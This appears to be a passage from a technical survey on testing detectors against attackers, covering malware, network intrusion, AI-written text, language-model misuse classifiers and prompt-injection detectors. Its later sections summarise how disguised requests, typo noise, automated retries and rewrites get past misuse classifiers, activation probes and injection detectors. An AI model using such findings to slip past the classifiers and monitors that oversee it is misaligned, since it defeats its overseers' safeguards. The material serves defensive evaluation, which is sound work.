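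The detector adapts by training two networks against each other. One extracts features from each file, and the other predicts from those features whether the file is old or new. Training rewards the first network for classifying files correctly and for making old and new files hard to tell apart. What it learns about old malware should therefore also apply to new malware. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether robustness would also carry over, so that hardening the detector on old files would protect it on new ones.

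How much hardening on old files helped depended on the attack. When the attack made small changes to the detector's input values, its average success rate was 28.6% against detectors hardened on recent files alone and 3.2% against those hardened on old files as well. Against the tool that alters working malware, hardening on recent files alone worked well and adding old ones gained little, as explained in the section on adversarial training. The researchers attribute the difference to the tool making changes specific to each file, so what a detector learns from old files doesn't transfer well.

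Hardening on recent malware alone is practical to do every month. Generating the altered files took about half an hour with 30 parallel processes, and the whole update took 0.76 hours, versus 0.24 hours without hardening. This agrees with the Android result that a team should harden on the newest malware at each update. However, the Windows detectors learned from only one month of recent files at a time, and the study did not test a detector hardened once and then updated.

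The tool evaded the unhardened detector only 12.9% of the time, but this should not count as evidence that adapting to drift makes a detector robust. The tool succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv, which reads a file's bytes directly, and Li and colleagues think their image network ignores small local changes. Direct changes to the input values evaded the unhardened detector every time. The tool's success rate also varied across the five months, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a team that tested only one version could easily get a misleading result.

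The threshold also made a large difference. Against one version hardened only on recent files, small changes to input values succeeded 18% of the time at a 2% false-positive rate and 40% of the time at the higher threshold that gave a 0.5% rate. The sets of test files were not identical, but a higher threshold generally makes evasion easier because the attacker doesn't have to lower the score as far.

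### Attacks on drift detectors

A team can also choose files for analysts to review by using a drift detector, a separate program that looks for inputs unlike the training data. It might catch an altered file that the main detector confidently passes, but an attacker can try to fool both. Yang and colleagues tested this with two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, which measure unfamiliarity differently.

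CADE uses a neural network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the file from it. Training places files of the same class close together and keeps harmless and malicious files apart. For each class, CADE then calculates

drift score = |d − m| ÷ (b × m)

where d is the new file's distance from the centre of the class, m is the median distance for that class's training files, and b is a constant. A file counts as drifted if its score is high for both classes.

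Transcendent measures how typical a file is of the class the detector chose. Suppose the detector labels a file harmless. If 40% of harmless training files are at least as unusual for their class as this file, its credibility is 0.40. If 5% of malicious training files are at least as unusual for their class as this file would be, its confidence is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. Transcendent multiplies the two to get 0.38, and treats files with the lowest products as the most drifted.

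In the main tests, analysts inspected the 500 most drifted files out of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the drift detector did not rank it among those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, built practice models from it and worked out a single alteration to apply to all malware.

Larger alterations worked better against the classifier alone. On Windows files, the attack's success rate rose from 78% to 100% as the researchers raised the limit on the size of the changes. With CADE in place, making an already large alteration larger could reduce overall success, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Transcendent was less useful against such files when it used the same kind of compressing network as CADE. Transcendent measures distance from the boundary between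 the classes, so a file far inside the harmless region can look typical even if no real harmless file is near it.

CADE's advantage also appeared in a poisoning test, where the attacker added a pattern to harmless files that later entered the training data. Adding more poisoned files could make the attack less successful overall. CADE's network has to keep the poisoned files distinct to reconstruct them accurately, and there is not enough room for all of them near the centre of the harmless class. The network therefore moves some of them away from the centre, along with malware that carries the same pattern.

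These results show that drift detectors are a useful obstacle, but an attacker who knows about CADE can make smaller changes. One of the practice models used CADE's kind of network, and alterations made with it lost less of their effect as they grew than those made with the other practice models. The Android tests may overstate what real attackers could do, because they let the attacker add any of 16,978 features without checking that a working app could contain them.

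### What to retest after each update

Before an updated detector replaces the old one, the team should test the new version for both clean and attacked performance. It can use the threat model and attack tools from its original comparison, with some changes:

1. Set the threshold again on recent harmless files that were not part of the update. Retraining can shift all the scores, so the old threshold may give a different false-positive rate.
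2. Measure clean detection on recent malware that was also kept out of the update. The analysts' batch is unsuitable because it consists of the cases that the detector found hardest. A random sample is fairer, but at 1% malware the team would need about 3,000 files to get 30 malicious ones, so it will probably have to add malware that other tools or investigations have confirmed.
3. Run the attacks again on the new version, retraining any that learn from the detector and adding fragments from recent harmless programs. Altered files saved from an earlier test show only whether the new version stops old attacks.
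4. Run both versions on the same ordinary and altered malware, including the saved files, and list everything that only the old version caught. With 300 malicious files, a detection rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the averages alone can hide a real loss.
5. Put some altered malware through the procedure that selects files for analysts and count how many it selects. If it selects almost none, the team can't rely on active learning to correct the detector after an attack, and should send analysts some randomly chosen files as well.

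After retraining a monotone detector, the team can check that its guarantee against added content still holds instead of testing it with attacks that add content. The weights that the design requires to be non-negative must still be non-negative, and added content must not be able to lower any new feature. The team still has to measure clean performance and test the detector against attackers who remove or encrypt content.

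If the new version fails one of these tests, the team can keep using the old one while it adds the missed files to the training data and tries again. During that delay, the old version continues to miss new malware.

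## Network traffic, AI-generated content and language-model prompts

Choosing a malware detector is simpler because attackers usually only add content and nobody alters the harmless files. Detectors of network intrusions, AI-written text and harmful prompts also have to work both with and without an attacker, but these two conditions don't always hold for them.

| Detector | What the attacker can change | What limits the attacker | Does the attacker only add? |
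|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | The number, size and timing of their own packets and connections | The attack must still work, and the victim's replies are largely outside their control | Often, but additions can lower averages |
| AI-written text | Any word, and details such as spacing | The text must keep its meaning | No |
| Language-model misuse | The whole request | The model must still understand it and answer usefully | No |
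| Prompt injection | Text placed in a web page, email or other document | The model must still follow the hidden instruction | Yes, but they can word the addition however they like |

### Network traffic

Intrusion detectors usually read flows, records that summarise a connection by features such as its duration, number of packets and average packet size. Linked features and a lack of feedback hamper attackers here. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, also point out that some changes to traffic break the rules of the network protocol and that frequent probing can itself raise an alert.

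An attacker can easily send extra packets but can't leave out the ones the attack needs, so it is often reasonable to assume that the attacker only adds packets. But extra small packets lower a flow's average packet size, so a monotone detector would need features that can only rise as packets are added, such as totals.

Additions are a more obvious threat to detectors that treat the network as a graph, with addresses as points and flows as lines between them. These detectors judge each flow partly by the connections around it, so an attacker who controls one machine can disguise malicious flows by opening harmless connections to other machines. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, hardened such detectors with a form of adversarial training. They first trained each detector on ordinary traffic, then continued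 training while adding growing numbers of harmless flows reassigned to addresses with few connections. They altered harmless flows because attackers add harmless flows.

Average clean F1 rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.962 for five botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and from 0.994 to 0.995 for eight other threats. For the botnets, the detection rate rose from 94.0% to 95.3%, but precision fell from 98.0% to 97.4%. With ten harmless flows for each malicious one, these figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.19% to 0.25%, which means about a third more false alarms.

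Hardening improved detection under attack most for a botnet called Menti. When attackers added harmless connections, the ordinary detector caught 2.7% of Menti's flows on average and the hardened one caught 92.6%. Adding many malicious connections sometimes made an attack easier to detect because it created a recognisable pattern.

These results agree with the Android tests, in which adversarial training reduced several neural networks' performance on clean data only slightly or not at all. But the attackers chose their connections at random and couldn't see the detector's verdicts. An adaptive attacker who chose connections to fool the hardened detector might do much better.

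### Opposite results for random forests

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors on traffic from internet-connected devices: a random forest, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences), and another neural network that the researchers call a CNN. They altered the test records with a quick one-step attack and a stronger 40-step attack, limiting each change to 0.01 or 0.1 standard deviations of a feature.

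| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Limit 0.01, one step | Limit 0.01, 40 steps | Limit 0.1, one step | Limit 0.1, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 |
| CNN | 99.1 | 95.5 | 85.4 | 49.5 | 28.7 |
| LSTM | 99.4 | 85.0 | 68.6 | 51.3 | 29.6 |

The random forest was the most accurate detector on clean data but failed at the smallest change. Its 26.8% accuracy is about what a program would score by labelling every record harmless, since 26.9% of them were. High clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness here, but three detectors whose clean accuracies are within a percentage point of one another are not enough evidence that more accurate detectors are generally more fragile. Raj and colleagues recommend the CNN, but its advantage disappeared under the strongest attack.

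Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found the opposite for random forests on different data. A random forest still detected 99.7% of altered attacks, more than either neural network in the study.

The threat models probably explain much of the difference. Raj and colleagues let all 30 features change, including each flow's identifier and timestamp, and altered harmless records as well as malicious ones. Zaro removed identifiers and timestamps and let the attacker change only 42 of the remaining 82 features, mostly ones that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends. Zaro suspects that the forest relies heavily on the other 40, such as those describing the victim's replies, but didn't test this. The scoring also differed. Raj and colleagues counted an error when a detector recognised an attack but gave it the wrong one of 12 labels.

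A team therefore shouldn't adopt either ranking before working out which features an attacker on its own network could change.

### Altered attacks and new attacks

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks in place of new ones, since examples of new attacks are scarce. As a check, Zaro left whole families of attacks out of the training data and tested the detectors on those. The detectors that alterations had barely affected missed most flows from some of the unseen families, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

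The main experiment used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used network traffic dataset. Zaro set every detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and repeated the experiment with five random samples of the data. Several methods were used to alter the attacks, and their changes at most roughly doubled a typical feature. To test the detectors on unseen attacks, Zaro retrained each one six times, leaving out a different attack family each time.

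| Detection rate (%) | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, strongest tested alteration | Unseen families, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 100.0 | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| Transformer (neural network) | 99.9 | 94.6 | 22.8 |

An altered attack resembles the original, which the detector has learned to recognise, but a new attack family may produce very different traffic. All four detectors caught nearly every flow from distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines, even when they had not trained on that family. This is probably because the training data still included similar floods from single machines. But XGBoost caught only 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of unseen password-guessing attacks.

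The robustness scores and the scores for unseen families both ranked the two tree-based detectors above the two neural networks. But the robustness scores didn't help to choose between the tree-based detectors, which were equally robust although the random forest caught nearly twice as much of the unseen traffic. The random forest's results also varied by chance, from over 80% of unseen port scans caught in two of the five runs to about 25% in the other three, so a team that trained it only once could easily be misled.

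Weak attacks don't seem to explain the gap, at least for the tree-based detectors. Zaro ran an exact search on a sample of flows and proved that, for at least 99.8% of them, no permitted change of that size would evade detection. There is no such proof for the neural networks. Larger changes, about fivefold for a typical feature, reduced their detection rates to 18.7% and 66.7%.

Many altered flows were inconsistent. For example, some had a bytes-per-second figure that didn't match their total bytes and duration. Correcting these inconsistencies hardly changed the results. On a second collection of traffic, three of the detectors caught between 96.3% and 99.8% of altered attacks, but only 83.3% (random forest), 71.0% (XGBoost) and 28.5% (convolutional network) of attacks from unseen families.

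Zaro also tested two detectors that learn only what harmless traffic looks like. They did worse, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of unseen attacks on average, although this approach might seem better suited to new attacks. Harmless traffic includes many unusual patterns, and at a 1% false-positive rate, a detector flags an attack only if it looks stranger than about 99% of harmless traffic.

A detector therefore needs separate scores for robustness and for detection of new attacks. Robustness measures how hard it is to disguise an attack that the detector was trained to catch, and is a poor guide to how well it detects attacks that nobody has recorded yet. A team can estimate detection of new attacks by leaving one attack family out of training at a time, which takes only a few extra training runs. It should measure detection at a fixed false-positive rate, because a detector can have a high area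 under the ROC curve and still miss most attacks. XGBoost's area under the curve for unseen port scans was 0.949, but it caught only a tenth of them.

The same distinction applies to malware, where a monotone detector's guarantee does not help against a new family that the detector misses. Zaro did not test whether adversarial training helps with new families, and the question remains open.

### AI-written text

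For a detector of AI-written text, the equivalent of malware is machine-written text that someone passes off as human. A person trying to evade the detector can replace every word while keeping the meaning, so a guarantee that the detector withstands added text would be of little use.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors, with each threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human text. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that five of the detectors caught.

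| Detection rate (%) | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Some words replaced with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74 | 68 | 30 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69 | 59 | 22 |
| Lastde | 41 | 18 | 9 |
| RADAR | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23 | 19 | 17 |

Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and Lastde measure how predictable the text is to a language model, while RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier learned from labelled examples. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms makes text less predictable, so detection rates fell most for the first three. The two trained classifiers lost much less, but they caught so little before the attack that Binoculars still did better. Binoculars had the highest detection rate of all nine detectors in each of these conditions, so a team would not have to choose between performance with and without an attack, as it does with detectors A and B.

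However, that conclusion depends on the type of text. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but did worse than guessing on some output from an older model, MPT. The source of the text affected eight of the nine detectors more than any alteration did.

Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts, which most earlier tests had left unchanged. People often run their own writing through grammar checkers and other software, which can make changes that readers don't see. When the researchers inserted invisible characters into human texts, Binoculars wrongly flagged 62% of them as AI-generated in one collection and 31% in another. A simpler detector flagged 98% and 100%. Removing the invisible characters before scoring brought the simpler detector's false-positive rate back to about 1%, but no similar clean-up can undo synonym replacement.

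The texts in these collections date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be harder to detect. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tests five detectors on rewrites by current models, including commercial "humanizers" designed to make AI text pass as human. Only one detector separated the rewrites from human writing with an area under the ROC curve above 0.8 (0.5 is chance). The paper also warns that a rewrite can change a number or drop a name while keeping nearly the same overall meaning. Tests of evasion should therefore check that the rewritten text is still accurate, just as malware tests should check that an altered program still works.

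### Alterations without an attacker

A detector of AI-written text may receive altered text even if nobody is trying to evade it. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers, with no attempt at evasion, reduced the accuracy of trained detectors by 12 to 13 percentage points.

Editing by a language model can also make a person's own work look machine-written. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models existed. Neither detector flagged any original abstract, so by the 3/n rule their true false-positive rates were probably below about 1%. After a language model polished the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. When the researchers put all the AI rewrites,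 including abstracts the model had written from scratch, through a humanizer, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer of the results.

In this test, authors who openly used AI to improve their writing were much more likely to be flagged than people who used a humanizer to hide AI writing. The comparison is limited because the researchers asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. They also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts were still accurate.

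A university that bans all AI assistance would want a detector to flag an abstract polished with AI, but one that allows AI help with language would consider that flag a false alarm. A team therefore has to decide which edits it permits before it can measure a false-positive rate.

Images raise the same difficulty because websites routinely resize and compress uploads. A fair test of a generated-image detector should therefore compress real photographs and generated images in the same way.

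### Misuse of language models

AI companies use detectors to stop people from getting dangerous help from a language model. An attacker can rephrase, disguise or split up a request, but the model still has to understand it and give a useful answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this limit at the AI company Anthropic. Two kinds of disguise that got past earlier detectors reduced a model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Evasion therefore makes the model less useful to the attacker, but the size of this effect varies widely, and new disguises might reduce it.

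The researchers compared four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous-generation system classified requests and answers separately. The other three classify each answer together with its request, which makes disguised attempts easier to recognise. Two of these are cascades, which send only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more computation. The newest system's first stage is a probe, a small classifier that uses the language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text).

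Paid testers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to most of eight dangerous questions. In the table, a strategy is a serious weakness if it worked on more than five questions.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Request and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
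| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The previous generation had the worst figures on both measures. The newest system had the lowest rate of weaknesses but refused slightly more ordinary traffic than the two remaining systems. However, testers found its one weakness in 198,000 attempts, so its true rate could be as high as about 2.8 per 100,000, which is above the rate measured for the previous generation. The test rules also changed between systems. The saving in computing power is much clearer, because the newest system needs 3.5% as much as the previous generation.

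The refusal rates include correct refusals, so the false-positive rates are probably somewhat lower. The table also doesn't show how many undisguised harmful requests each system misses, so it covers only part of clean performance. Paid testing can miss weaknesses that specialists would find. None of the paid testers found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

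*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of clean performance for a probe at Reflection AI designed to detect users who try to get a model to help with cyberattacks. In test sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions, which included security work that resembles misuse. A general-purpose language model set to a similar false-positive rate caught 72.7% of harmful passages. At the same threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

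Even that false-positive rate could be a problem if misuse is rare. If one coding session in 1,000 involved misuse and the probe caught every such session, only about 15% of its alerts would be correct. The rate also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates, because a long session has many more chances to trigger an alert than a single exchange.

To measure the probe's performance under attack, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had developed against the underlying model. Of these attacks, 8.27% had succeeded against the model, and only 0.56% both succeeded and went unflagged by the probe. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so one that adapts to it may succeed unflagged far more often. Even without adaptation, at least one attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

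Probes can also fail without an attacker. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors, averaging about three character changes per message, weaken a simple probe trained only on clean text. An attacker could easily make the same errors on purpose.

### Hidden instructions for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read email or browse the web, and this exposes it to prompt injection. Nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that the result that matters is the detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

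Many injection detectors do badly by this standard. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests them on harmless text that resembles an attack, such as writing about computer security. Two detectors trained on injections wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of it. Raising their thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because they gave about a third of these false positives an injection probability above 0.9. Detectors that flagged only 15% and 18% of this text caught far fewer attacks. One product tested in *AgentRedBench* (2026) flagged 13.6% of real harmless content but only 9.8% of attacks, so it would do more harm than good at that threshold.

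Better training data can remove many of these false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) finds that standard probes often react to the surrounding conversation, much as one Drebin detector learned to distinguish app markets. The standard probe flagged 80% of harmless conversations that closely matched attacked ones, while a new probe trained with such matched examples flagged 17%. The new probe also stopped 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that improvement came from a better classifier. These results are for applications included in the probe's training data, so a team with a new application would need to test it again.

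Testing a detector on a fixed list of prompt injections can't show how it would do against an attacker who revises them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) therefore includes a test in which one program works out why an injection failed and another uses the explanation to rewrite it. Even a few retries can matter. When *AgentRedBench* gave attackers up to five attempts against eight language models, about 35% of the attacks that eventually succeeded had failed the first time.

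## Choosing a detector when the chance of attack is unknown

A team that has tested its candidate detectors both with and without an attacker can choose which one to deploy without knowing the exact chance of attack. It only needs to know whether that chance is above or below a threshold, which it can calculate from the test results.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of attack, L₀ a detector's loss when nobody alters files, and L₁ its loss when attackers alter all the malicious ones. The expected loss is

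expected loss = (1 − p) × L₀ + p × L₁

Detectors A and B raise the same number of false alarms, so the team can compare them by the malicious files they miss. In a month with 1,000 malicious files, A misses 50 without an attack and 900 under attack, and B misses 200 in both cases. If the probability of an attack is p, A misses 50 + 850p files on average and B misses 200. These are equal at a break-even attack probability of 150 ÷ 850, or about 18%. A is the better choice below that probability, and B is above it.

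For any two detectors that are each better in one condition,

break-even probability = clean advantage ÷ (clean advantage + attacked advantage)

Here the clean advantage is the 150 extra files that A catches in a month without an attack, and the attacked advantage is the 700 extra files that B catches under attack.

Attackers may alter only some of the malicious files. Because misses add up file by file, p can also stand for the expected share of malicious files that attackers alter. If the team thinks there is a 30% chance of a campaign, and that a campaign would alter half the malicious files, p is 15%. A would then miss about 178 files a month on average, slightly fewer than B.

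When a team is unsure about p, only the average of its estimates affects the calculation. A team that thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 40% should use 22.5%. At that value, A would miss 241 files on average, so the team should choose B.

The harm from each miss matters more. If a missed file that an attacker has altered does three times the damage of an ordinary one, B's advantage under attack is equivalent to 2,100 ordinary misses instead of 700, and the break-even probability drops to 6.7%.

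### When false alarms differ

Running both detectors and acting on any file that either one flags guarantees no more misses than A's 50 in a quiet month and B's 200 under attack, but it can raise up to 198 false alarms instead of 99. Whether the extra 99 are worth it depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The best choice is as follows, assuming the worst case for the pair (no extra detections and 198 false alarms).

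| Cost of one miss | Choose A if p is | Choose the pair if p is | Choose B if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a false alarm | below 18% | never | above 18% |
| One false alarm | below 14% | 14% to 34% | above 34% |
| 10 false alarms | below 1.4% | 1.4% to 93% | above 93% |
| 100 false alarms | below 0.14% | 0.14% to 99.3% | above 99.3% |

The pair is never the best option if a miss does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does ten times as much harm, the pair is best for almost any plausible p, so the team hardly needs to estimate the chance of attack. Many security teams are probably in this position, since a false alarm may take an analyst half an hour and a successful intrusion may take weeks to clean up.

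Some teams can't handle any more false alarms. The hypothetical stricter thresholds from earlier would keep the pair to 99 false alarms, and the pair would miss at most 80 files in a quiet month and 260 under attack. A would then be the best choice when the chance of attack is below 4.5%, B when it is above 67%, and the pair in between.

### Four ways to choose

Instead of minimising expected loss, a team could choose the detector with the best worst case or the one with the smallest maximum regret. A detector's regret is how many more files it misses than the best candidate in the same condition. The team could also set a minimum for performance without an attack, then choose the detector that performs best under attack among those that meet it.

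| | Misses, none altered | Misses, all altered | Regret, none altered | Regret, all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50 | 900 | 0 | 700 |
| Detector B | 200 | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| Pair with stricter thresholds | 80 | 260 | 30 | 60 |

B has the best worst case, with 200 misses, while the pair has the smallest maximum regret, with 60. If the team insists on catching at least 90% of unaltered malware, B is ruled out, and the pair performs better under attack than A. If the minimum were 80%, the team would choose B, and at 95% it would have to choose A.

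Choosing by expected loss leads to the fewest misses over many months if the estimate of p is right, and it uses whatever the team knows about attackers. The team may know very little, but a rough estimate is often enough. If A and B are the only options, a team that can't say whether p is 30% or 90% should still choose B. The rule is unhelpful when the plausible range for p extends well to both sides of the break-even value. It can also understate the danger of a single very bad month, unless the loss figures include the extra harm.

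Choosing the detector with the best worst case requires no estimate of p, and it makes sense for a product that attackers can buy and test privately, because they are likely to find its worst case. But it ignores performance when there is no attack. If another detector missed 50 files in a quiet month and 201 under attack, the team would still choose B, and would miss 150 more files in every quiet month to catch one more under attack. A detector normally misses at least as many files under attack as without one, so this rule amounts to assuming that p is 100%.

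Regret takes both conditions into account. With only two candidates, choosing the smaller worst regret gives the same answer as minimising expected loss with p at 50%. That is a reasonable starting point for a team with no idea of the chance of attack, but a poor one for a team with evidence that attacks are rare. With more candidates, adding a detector the team wouldn't choose can change which of the others it should choose. Suppose a vendor offers a detector that misses 600 unaltered files and 100 altered ones. Its worst regret is 550, so the team wouldn't choose it. But its good result under attack raises the pair's regret in that condition from 60 to 160, while B's worst regret stays at 150, so under this rule the team should switch from the pair to B. Before using the rule, a team should therefore remove any candidate it would never deploy.

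A minimum detection rate on unaltered malware is easy to explain to managers, and it suits a team with a real requirement, such as a contract that specifies a detection rate. Without one, the minimum is arbitrary and may determine which detector is chosen. Detector B catches 80% of unaltered malware, so a minimum of 81% would exclude it no matter how common attacks were.

### The same rules on published results

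The monotone Android detector MalSets and its unconstrained version, the set model, give a real example. The set model has a clean F1 of 48.1%, while MalSets has 38.4% with or without an attacker who adds content. The F1 scores in the next table come from Herzog and colleagues. The break-even probabilities and regrets are new calculations from those scores, with loss measured in points of F1. MalSets' worst regret is 9.7 points in every row.

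| Attacker | Are altered apps in the retraining data? | Set model's attacked F1 (%) | Break-even probability | Set model's worst regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | No | 2.3 | 21% | 36.1 |
| Sees scores, keeps random fragments that lower them | No | 17.6 | 32% | 20.8 |
| Adds random fragments that the detector can read | No | 25.7 | 43% | 12.7 |
| Adds random fragments with no knowledge | No | 29.2 | 51% | 9.2 |
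| Sees scores, searches systematically | No | 36.0 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Fully informed, avoids labelling | Yes | 30.3 | 54% | 8.1 |
| Fully informed, stops early | Yes | 36.7 | 85% | 1.7 |

MalSets has the better worst case in every row. Which detector the other rules favor depends on the attacker and on retraining. If altered apps stay out of the retraining data and the attacker is fully informed, MalSets has the smaller worst regret, and it has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 21%. If analysts regularly find and label altered apps, the set model has the smaller worst regret, and MalSets is the better choice only if attacks are more likely than not. For this pair of detectors, a team may therefore learn more by checking whether altered malware reaches its analysts than by refining its estimate of p.

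The break-even probabilities of 80% and 85% are the least certain. Across training runs, the set model's attacked F1 has a standard deviation of 3.5 points in the first case and 1.9 in the second. If that F1 were one standard deviation higher, the set model would be better at any p in both cases. If it were one standard deviation lower, the break-even probabilities would fall to 62% and 73%.

Adding a third detector can change the answer here too. DRMD, a neural network from the same tests, has a clean F1 of 43.6% and an F1 of 34.1% when the attacker avoids labelling. Its worst regret is 4.5 points, the lowest of the three. But it has the lowest expected loss only if p is between about 54% and 55%, so a team that minimises expected loss would almost never choose it. Requiring a minimum clean F1 gives erratic results. A team that sets the minimum at 38% would choose MalSets, but at 40% it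 would have to choose among detectors whose F1 a fully informed attacker can reduce to 2.3% or less if retraining excludes altered apps.

F1 is convenient for these calculations because it is what researchers publish, but it is a poor measure of loss. Take two detectors tested on 1,000 malicious apps. One misses 616 and raises 616 false alarms. The other misses 400 and raises about 1,525 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 38.4%, so the calculation treats them as equally good, which is correct only if a miss costs about 4.2 times as much as a false alarm. That ratio also changes with the score. In general,

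implied cost of a miss, in false alarms = 2 ÷ F1 − 1

A miss counts as much as 3.2 false alarms when a detector's F1 is 48.1%, and as much as 86 when it is 2.3%. For a real team, the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm doesn't change like this from one detector to another.

Misses also rise in proportion to the share of malware that attackers alter, but F1 generally doesn't change that way. If attackers alter half the malware in a month, a detector's F1 is generally not halfway between its clean and attacked scores. The table's p can therefore stand for the chance of an attack on all the malware, but not for the share that attackers alter. These tests used about 10% malware, so a team with 1% should recalculate these figures from its own detection and false-positive rates.

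### How much security costs in theory

These rules choose among a given set of detectors. Another question is whether one detector could combine A's clean performance with B's resistance to attack. Mathematicians have answered this exactly for some simple problems.

Ren, Yan and Mo (2017), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, consider a system that has to work out which of two states is true, such as whether an intrusion is under way, from the readings of m sensors. An attacker may control up to n of them and make them report anything. The defender knows n but not which sensors are affected. As readings accumulate, the probability of a wrong decision shrinks exponentially, roughly as

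error after k rounds of readings ≈ e^(−rate × k)

A detector's efficiency is this rate when there is no attacker. Its security is the rate against the worst possible attacker, who knows how the detector works. No detector can exceed these limits:

efficiency ≤ m × C

security ≤ (m − 2n) × C (or zero, if the attacker controls half the sensors or more)

where C measures how quickly the readings of one honest sensor distinguish the two states. The attacker costs the defender 2n sensors instead of n because of a trick. When the true state is 0, the attacker can make n sensors behave as they would in state 1. When it is 1, the attacker can make n different sensors behave as they would in state 0. Those 2n sensors then look the same in both cases, and only the other m − 2n provide any information. If there are no others, every detector has zero security, and the team might as well use the most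 efficient one.

A further limit links the two rates, because a detector with very high security may be unable to reach the maximum efficiency. The researchers describe a detector that achieves the best possible combinations. The user chooses a target level of security, and the detector then works as follows:

1. Calculate how strongly each sensor's readings so far favour one state over the other.
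2. If the readings of some group of m − n sensors together fit state 0 closely enough, given the target, decide on state 0. Otherwise, make the same check for state 1.
3. If neither state passes, add up the evidence from all the sensors, as an ordinary detector would.

In one example, an attacker may control two of nine sensors. Each honest sensor gives a positive reading 2% of the time in one state and 60% of the time in the other. The maximum efficiency is 2.88 and the maximum security is 1.60. With a security target of 1.43, about 89% of the maximum, the detector still reaches full efficiency. In the long run, each new round of readings divides its error by about 18 without an attacker and by about 4 with one. Raising the target to 1.60 would, by the researchers' formula, reduce efficiency by about 5%, to about 2.73.

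Less careful designs lose much more performance. A common robust method discards the n highest and n lowest sensor readings and averages the rest. It achieves the maximum security but only seven-ninths of the maximum efficiency, because it discards good evidence even when nobody is attacking. Counting positive readings, with the threshold chosen for the worst case, performed worse than the new detector both with and without an attack, with an efficiency of 1.68 and a security of 0.69.

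If the two states are mirror images of each other, one detector can have both the maximum efficiency and the maximum security. This happens, for example, when a sensor is wrong equally often in either state, or when its readings have the same bell-shaped spread around two different averages. An attacker still slows the detector down in these cases, but preparing for an attack doesn't make it less efficient when there is no attacker.

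The same approach shows when it is worth protecting some of the sensors from attack. Protection raises the maximum security only if it covers more than m − 2n sensors, the number an attacker would leave informative anyway. With nine sensors and two under attack, protecting up to five does not change the maximum. With four under attack, protecting three would triple it.

These results are encouraging for a team with several independent sources of evidence, such as a file's contents, its network traffic and the reputation of its sender. They don't show that A and B could be merged without loss, because both detectors read the same file and an attacker who alters it can affect both at once. A file also provides limited evidence, while the theory describes what happens as readings accumulate indefinitely.

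### When the clean and robust optimum coincide

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, analyse a single classifier whose inputs the attacker can shift by a limited amount. In the simplest version, each input is one number. Malicious inputs have a bell-shaped distribution around +μ and harmless ones have the same distribution around −μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can move any input by up to ε, where ε is less than μ. The best classifier flags an input if its number is above a threshold, which is

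without an attacker: q ÷ 2μ

with an attacker: q ÷ 2(μ − ε)

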